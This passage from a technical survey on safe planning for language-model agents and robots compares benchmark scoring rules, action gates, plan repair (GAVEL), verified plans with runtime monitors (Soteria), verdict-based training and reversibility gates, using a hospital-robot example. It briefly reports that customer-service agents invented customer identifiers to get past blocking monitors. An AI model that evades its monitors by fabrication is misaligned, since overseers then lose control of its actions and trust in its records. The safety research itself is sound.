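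Zhang and colleagues also added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks. GPT-5-mini still wrote valid plans almost every time, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 points, a drop that a hospital testing only for valid plans would have missed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their study. The models are given a symbolic description, so they don't have to detect the child or the wet floor, and the tasks have no random outcomes or continuous motion. The researchers expect deployed robots to fail at least as often, because a model that can't plan safely from a complete description is unlikely to do better with camera images. That is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't test it on robots. The models also date from November 2025 or earlier.

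### How much of S ≈ F × SI follows from the definitions

Zhang and colleagues found that S is close to F × SI, with an R² of 0.99 across the 23 models. They conclude that larger open-weight models are safer mainly because more of their plans work. Much of this fit would have appeared regardless of how the models behaved.

Take a single plan, and let each measure be 1 or 0. If the plan is valid, all its preconditions hold, so the relaxed run is the same as the real one and S = SI. If it is not valid, S = F = 0. In both cases

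S = F · SI

exactly. Averaging over the tasks gives

mean(S) = mean(F) · mean(SI) + cov(F, SI),

where the covariance is positive if a model tends to avoid danger on the same tasks for which it writes valid plans, and negative if it tends to avoid danger on the others. The only thing left for the data to decide is the size of the covariance.

Models with a very high or very low F have little room to depart from the line, because S is close to SI when F is near 1 and close to 0 when F is near 0. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the definitions alone put S between 71.2% and 71.6%. F is above 90% for five of the 23 models and below about 20% for eight, so these 13 would lie close to the line almost regardless of how safely they planned.

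F × SI matches S less closely for the mid-range models, which are the best test of it. It overestimates S for all of them. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, F × SI is 25.1% and S is 16.8%, so the estimate is about 50% too high. R² stays near 1 because the 23 values of S range from 0 to 81%, and an error of 8 points is small by comparison.

Based on the figures for Qwen3-Coder-480B, about 65% of its invalid plans avoided danger in the relaxed run, compared with 31.5% of its valid ones. One possible reason is that a safe plan often needs an extra step, which gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Another is that an invalid plan may leave out the step that would have caused danger. An empty plan scores 1 on SI by definition, just as a robot that never leaves the dock can be proved to avoid unsafe states.

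Invalid plans weaken the claim that safety awareness hardly grows with size. Llama 3.2 3B has an SI of 41.4%, but 99.5% of its plans were invalid, so its SI describes almost nothing except invalid plans and can't be meaningfully compared with the SI of a model whose plans work.

Zhang and colleagues checked SI in two ways. Across 110,001 pairs of model and task, SI always matched the real verdict on valid plans. The definitions already imply this, so the check mainly shows that the program works. They also read a sample of 50 plans and agreed with SI every time about whether the model had tried to avoid the danger. This second check provides evidence about invalid plans, though the sample is small. The comparison between strong planners doesn't depend on either check, because it uses safety precision and involves only valid plans.

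### The same plans under three scoring rules

The three studies differ most in what happens after a false precondition. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the run. The environments used by Rezaeian and colleagues reject the call and let the agent continue. For SI, Zhang and colleagues make the precondition true. Here are four plans for the robot at the dock with 5 units, supposing that a rejected command costs nothing:

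| Plan | Executable | Reaches the ward if a failed step ends the run | Reaches the ward if the robot can continue | Valid and safe | Avoids danger in the relaxed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift route | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Straight to the ward, then the lift route | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Corridor route | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hall, then lift, then stop | yes | no | no | no | yes |

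Ending the run at the first mistake suits settings where one wrong action may do lasting harm. It shows exactly where the agent first went wrong, but not whether it would have recovered. Letting the run continue shows whether the agent recovers, and it suits software that rejects bad calls harmlessly. Neither rule catches the corridor route unless the designer has written the ban into the preconditions or the goal. DESPITE catches it, but the models it tests write the whole plan at once, so they can't react to errors.

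The robot at the dock with only 4 units is a harder case, because the right response is to decline the delivery. DESPITE has no such tasks, since its generator keeps only tasks that have a safe plan. The hidden-model benchmark could include one if the designer wrote the safety limits as preconditions, which would make "unsolvable" the correct answer. But a language model might give this answer by mistakenly treating the ward as out of range, when only the safety limits rule out the delivery.

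## Checks before and during execution

The robot at the dock with 4 units of battery should not attempt the delivery, but a planner that overlooks the limits will send it anyway. Designers therefore often put a gate between the planner and the machine, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks some of them. The gate's guarantees depend on what it checks.

### Three gates

Let s be the current state and a the proposed action. As before, L is the set of states within the safety limits, and W is the set of states from which the goal is safely reachable.

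| Gate | Permits a in s if |
|---|---|
| Precondition gate | a is applicable in s |
| One-step safety gate | a is applicable in s and δ(s, a) is in L |
| Reachability gate | a is applicable in s and δ(s, a) is in W |

Every state in W is also in L, so each gate is at least as strict as the one above it. The next table shows where the hospital robot, which has no wait action, ends up if it stops at the first refusal.

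| Start and orders | Precondition gate | One-step safety gate | Reachability gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, 4 units: hall, lift, landing, ward | ward with 0 | landing with 1 | dock with 4 |
| Dock, 5 units: hall, corridor, ward | ward with 2, through the corridor | hall with 4 | hall with 4 |
| Dock, 5 units: hall, dock, hall, lift, landing, ward | landing with 0 | lift with 1 | hall with 4 |

In the top row, the robot starts in a trap state. The precondition gate lets it finish the trip with an empty battery, the one-step gate leaves it stuck but unharmed on the landing, and the reachability gate blocks the first move.

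In the bottom row, the planner sends the robot back to the dock before it has used the lift. Returning is applicable and breaks no limit, but it leaves the robot in a trap state with 3 units, so only the reachability gate blocks it.

Under the reachability gate, a robot that starts in W stays there and always has a permitted move until it reaches the goal. If the robot can wait without penalty, the designer also has to require progress.

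The first two gates need only the current state and one application of the model. The third needs W, which changes with the goal and can be as hard to compute as a plan, so designers often settle for the weaker gates.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a precondition gate to language models that call software tools. It ranks the tools that seem relevant, gives probability zero to those whose preconditions are false, and picks from the rest. It then checks each result before storing it as a fact. With GPT-5.2, it completed 45% of a set of repository management tasks, compared with 39% for the best alternative. But its checks cover only one call at a time, so a series of permitted calls can still lead to a dead end. Rejecting a bad result keeps it out of the agent's records but doesn't undo what the call did.

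### Shields with a goal

In the work on winning regions, a shield was a gate that keeps an agent inside a chosen set of states. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Shielded FOND* (2024), use the word for the limit itself. Their problem consists of a domain whose actions may have several outcomes, a goal G and a formula φ, the shield. A strategy solves it if

- every run ends in a state where G holds, or every fair run does, for a strong cyclic solution;
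- φ holds for every opening segment of every run.

The formula can refer to the past, so it can express a rule such as "the cleaning robot may not leave a room before the room is clean". It covers every limit whose violation no later action can undo.

Assuming fairness can help guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, but not that it stays safe along the way. If failed attempts to enter the unreliable lift use no battery, the earlier retry policy also solves the shielded problem from 5 units. But if an attempt could make the robot skid into the wet corridor, no strategy that uses the lift would solve the problem, however rare the skid.

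Bonassi and colleagues translate these problems for ordinary planners in three ways. The first adds "φ has held throughout" to the goal, so the planner can still explore what the agent could do after breaking the limit. The second stops a run after a breach, as the compiler LCC does. The third forbids any action that could cause a breach, as TCORE does. In their experiments, the second and third were much more effective than the first.

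A shielded planner handles the limits and the goal together. When a planner pursues the goal and a separate one-step gate enforces the limits, both can work as designed and still leave the robot on the landing. A shielded planner would find no strategy for a robot that starts at the dock with 4 units.

Checking a complete plan before the robot moves also gives the assurance of a reachability gate, with less computation. If the plan is safe, its start state and every later state on its trace are in W, so there is no need to compute W, provided that the robot follows the plan and the model is right.

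### GAVEL: repair first, ask again later

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks plans in this way for household robots. A language model writes the plan, and a graph of rooms, objects and their relations serves as the model of the environment. The robot has nine actions, such as grasping and opening. Their preconditions concern whether the robot is near enough, whether the object allows the action, what the gripper holds and whether a closed container is in the way.

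The loop runs as follows:

1. The language model writes a plan for each task.
2. GAVEL rolls the plan forward on the graph and stops at the first false precondition.
3. It returns a verdict that lists any inapplicable action, unmet goals and broken safety rules.
4. If the model implies a correction, GAVEL makes it and returns to step 2. For a grasp from too far away, it inserts a move. For an object in a closed fridge, it inserts a move to the fridge and an "open" action.
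5. If no such correction exists, or the edits start to repeat, it sends the verdict to the language model and asks for a new plan, up to a limit such as five attempts.

The hospital robot illustrates the distinction in steps 4 and 5. If a plan omits entering the lift, the failed precondition determines the missing step. If a plan goes through the wet corridor, the broken limit doesn't determine another route, so someone has to choose one.

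On 100 tasks that needed 12 actions on average, Wang and colleagues compared the full loop with its parts. The table gives success rates and the average number of calls to the language model:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Calls | Qwen3-8B | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the first plan | 21.8% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Return errors to the language model | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Repair from the graph only | 67.7% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
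| GAVEL | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

For the smaller model, repairing the plan without further model calls worked better than questioning the model repeatedly. But repair alone was less successful than GAVEL with Qwen3-8B on 500 instructions with several tasks each. A method that derived the whole plan from differences between the current and desired graphs succeeded on 60.2%, compared with 92.6% for GAVEL. The 60.2% method failed on exactly the instructions that needed an appliance to change something, such as washing a plate.

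On a subset of 100 instructions, GAVEL also raised the scores of stronger models, from 24.6% to 99.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 38.6% to 99.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

These scores come from a simulator that applies symbolic action rules much like those in the graph, so they mostly measure whether GAVEL finds a plan that fits a correct model. They don't measure whether an arm can physically reach the plate. Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the instruction, which rolling the plan forward can't detect.

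"Safe" also has a narrow meaning in GAVEL. Like Weld and Etzioni's *restore* constraints, the rules require the robot to close containers it has opened and switch off dangerous appliances, and they apply to the finished plan. GAVEL ranks imperfect plans by applicability first, then the goal, then safety. A plan that cooks the meal but leaves the oven on therefore ranks above one that does neither. The published pseudocode also has no step that prevents execution if the attempts run out without a valid plan, so a designer who needs that guarantee would have to add one.

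### Soteria: a verified plan and a monitor

Checking a plan beforehand is not enough if the agent may depart from it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a verified plan with a gate for agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings. The plan can branch on what the tools return. Before the first tool call, a theorem prover checks that every call meets its contract, that some branch is always open until the plan ends, and that every possible run obeys the company's policy. A plan may end by refusing the customer's request, so always having an open branch doesn't guarantee that the customer gets what they asked for.

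During execution, a monitor examines each call together with the calls already made and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The agent can see the plan's remaining steps and look there for another way forward.

Blocking actions can't enforce every rule. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and a gate that refuses bad writes can't make the agent do the later read. Soteria checks before execution that every successful branch of the plan contains that read.

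On 207 tasks with four language models, no Soteria run broke a formalised rule. This follows from the design, since the monitor enforces the same rules that the evaluation tests. People had to validate those rules, and He and colleagues corrected some of them while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative.

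On a harder set of file and terminal tasks, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation. Soteria completed 18.6%, all without violations. It therefore completed more tasks without violations, but fewer tasks overall.

### SafeGen-LLM: training on the verdict

A validator's verdicts can also be used to improve the planner. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first trains language models on plans that VAL has accepted, then uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on VAL's verdict. The reward ranks outcomes from worst to best: an unreadable plan, a broken safety limit, a false precondition, an unmet goal and success. A plan that goes further before its first error gets a higher reward, but never as high as that of a plan with a less serious kind of error. This ranking puts safety ahead of reaching the goal, unlike GAVEL's.

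For Mistral-7B on block-stacking problems, the results were:

| | Before training | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0% | 66% | 82% |
| False precondition | 98% | 20% | 8% |
| Broken safety limit | 2% | 10% | 4% |

The untrained model had the fewest safety violations because its plans nearly always failed before they could break a limit. Invalid plans looked cautious in the DESPITE benchmark for the same reason.

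A larger model, Qwen3-14B, averaged 95.5% success over four domains, with safety violations in at most 2% of plans in any domain. Training lowers the error rate but doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is valid, so a validator still has to check each one. When Fan and colleagues added a loop that returned errors to the trained model, success rose to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts. The untrained model reached only 25% in the same loop.

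### Why reversibility matters

All these checks assume that the program has an accurate record of the current state. In the lunar work of Huang and colleagues, a robot may have to act on an incorrect inventory. The robot keeps a record of what it has verified, which marks each fact as true, false or undecided. A precondition known to be false blocks any action that depends on it, while an undecided one blocks only irreversible actions. When undecided preconditions block an action, the robot finds the set of measurements that would settle them before their deadlines with the least effort.

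Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action ever runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that

- the facts the robot trusts at the start are true;
- actions change only the facts listed among their effects, and measurements change nothing;
- any other changes affect only facts that telemetry reads, and none occurs between that reading and the next action;
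- every conclusive measurement is correct, though a sensor may also return "undecided".

In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the gate let no such hazardous action through. A rule that permits every action unless a precondition is known to be false let one through in about 7% of trials. With the gate, no hazardous actions occurred at sensor error rates up to 2%, and 4 of 1,000 trials had them at 10%. The rate in the detailed rover simulation was 0.7%.

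In 58 runs of that simulation, a language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more. The gate withheld all 23. The missing check was usually to read a serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds but could take much longer if the robot was already holding the cargo, because it needed an empty gripper to read the plate.

Requiring proof for reversible actions as well made the robot slower and sometimes left it stuck. The robot could identify the item in its gripper only by putting it down on a free support, but it had to empty its gripper to find out whether a support was free. With the gate that allowed reversible guesses, the robot could try a support and carry on.

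The harm a false precondition can cause depends partly on whether the robot can carry out the action anyway. If a storage slot is empty, the robot can't pick up the spare part and loses a few seconds. But it can physically remove a live module without approval from Earth, so only the gate that checks for approval can prevent the removal.

The other question is whether the robot can recover from a mistake. Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if reversible actions can't restore the earlier state. By that definition, every move the hospital robot makes is irreversible, because it drains the battery. But if the robot starts with 10 units of charge, a wasted trip from the dock to the hall and back hardly matters, because it leaves 8 units and a delivery needs 5. If the robot starts with 6, the same trip leaves 4, which is too few for a safe delivery. It is therefore better to check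 whether a mistake takes the robot out of W than whether the mistake can be undone.

An action classed as reversible can also fail in a way the robot can't undo. Picking up and placing an item counts as reversible, but the lunar robot dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts and had no way to pick them up from the ground, which ended 5 of its 58 runs. The theorem still held, because it covers only irreversible actions and doesn't guarantee that the goal stays reachable. A separate theorem about completion assumes that a valid plan exists at every point in the mission and that the planner always finds one.

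### Block or replan

A gate can refuse an action without determining what the agent should do next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that most enforcement systems block the action, log it or abort the task. One system, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. None generates new plan steps that respect the limits and lead to the goal.

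The systematic search ended in May 2026, before GAVEL and Soteria appeared. A later check found 11 relevant works that the review had missed. The gap has since narrowed, but neither GAVEL nor Soteria closes it. GAVEL repairs plans before the robot acts on them. Soteria offers the remaining branches of a plan, and if none of them fits, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning.

In one study in the review, blocking stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer service agents, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents invented customer identifiers to get round the refusals. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study with two fairly small models. By contrast, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%, which suggests that offering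 an alternative matters more than refusing.

Replanning also did better in the lunar missions. The two conventional systems completed none of the seven missions with unforeseen faults and stopped to wait for new instructions. The robot with a language model planner and the gate completed 20 of 21 runs. After engineers had learned of the faults and revised the procedures, one conventional system completed four of the six missions they retried and the other completed all six. Replanning therefore helps most when nobody has foreseen the problem.

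Replanning can help only if a safe route remains from where the robot is blocked. When a gate stops the hospital robot in the hall with 4 units, on its way to the corridor, a planner can send it to the lift. But if a one-step gate stops it on the landing with 1 unit, no safe route remains, and repeated requests only make the planner more likely to look for a loophole. The right response is then to report that the delivery needs a recharge or a waiver.

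The lunar robot can give such a report. When it stops, it names an irreversible action that, given the available evidence, no policy could safely perform during the rest of the mission. The report proves the mission impossible only if every way of completing it requires that action.

### When stopping is unsafe

Blocking an action is cautious only if the agent can safely stay where it is. A cave diver can't, and neither can a car in moving traffic. Suppose a customer asks an airline's software agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare. If a monitor allows the cancellation and then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the seat nor the money. Checking the whole plan first would have revealed the problem before the booking was cancelled.

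An early warning can help when a full plan isn't available. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the review by Dantas and colleagues, uses earlier runs to estimate the probability of a future violation. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. That may be enough time to pull over, whereas a gate that reacts at the last step leaves only bad options.

A designer can also compute the states from which a robot can safely reach an acceptable stopping place. In the bottom row of the gate table, the one-step gate left the hospital robot in the lift with 1 unit. The robot was unharmed, but patients couldn't use the lift. Suppose the hospital allows the robot to rest anywhere within its limits except in the lift. Running the backward algorithm with these resting places as the goal shows that the robot needs at least 2 units in the lift to get out safely.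 A gate based on these states would have kept the robot in the hall instead of letting it enter the lift with 1 unit.

This fallback gate is weaker than the reachability gate because the ward is also a resting place. From the dock with 4 units, it still lets the robot travel to the landing and get stuck there. It is mainly useful after bad luck, such as when a failed attempt to enter the lift leaves the robot in the hall with 3 units. The delivery is then no longer safely reachable, but the robot can still safely reach a safe place to wait for help.
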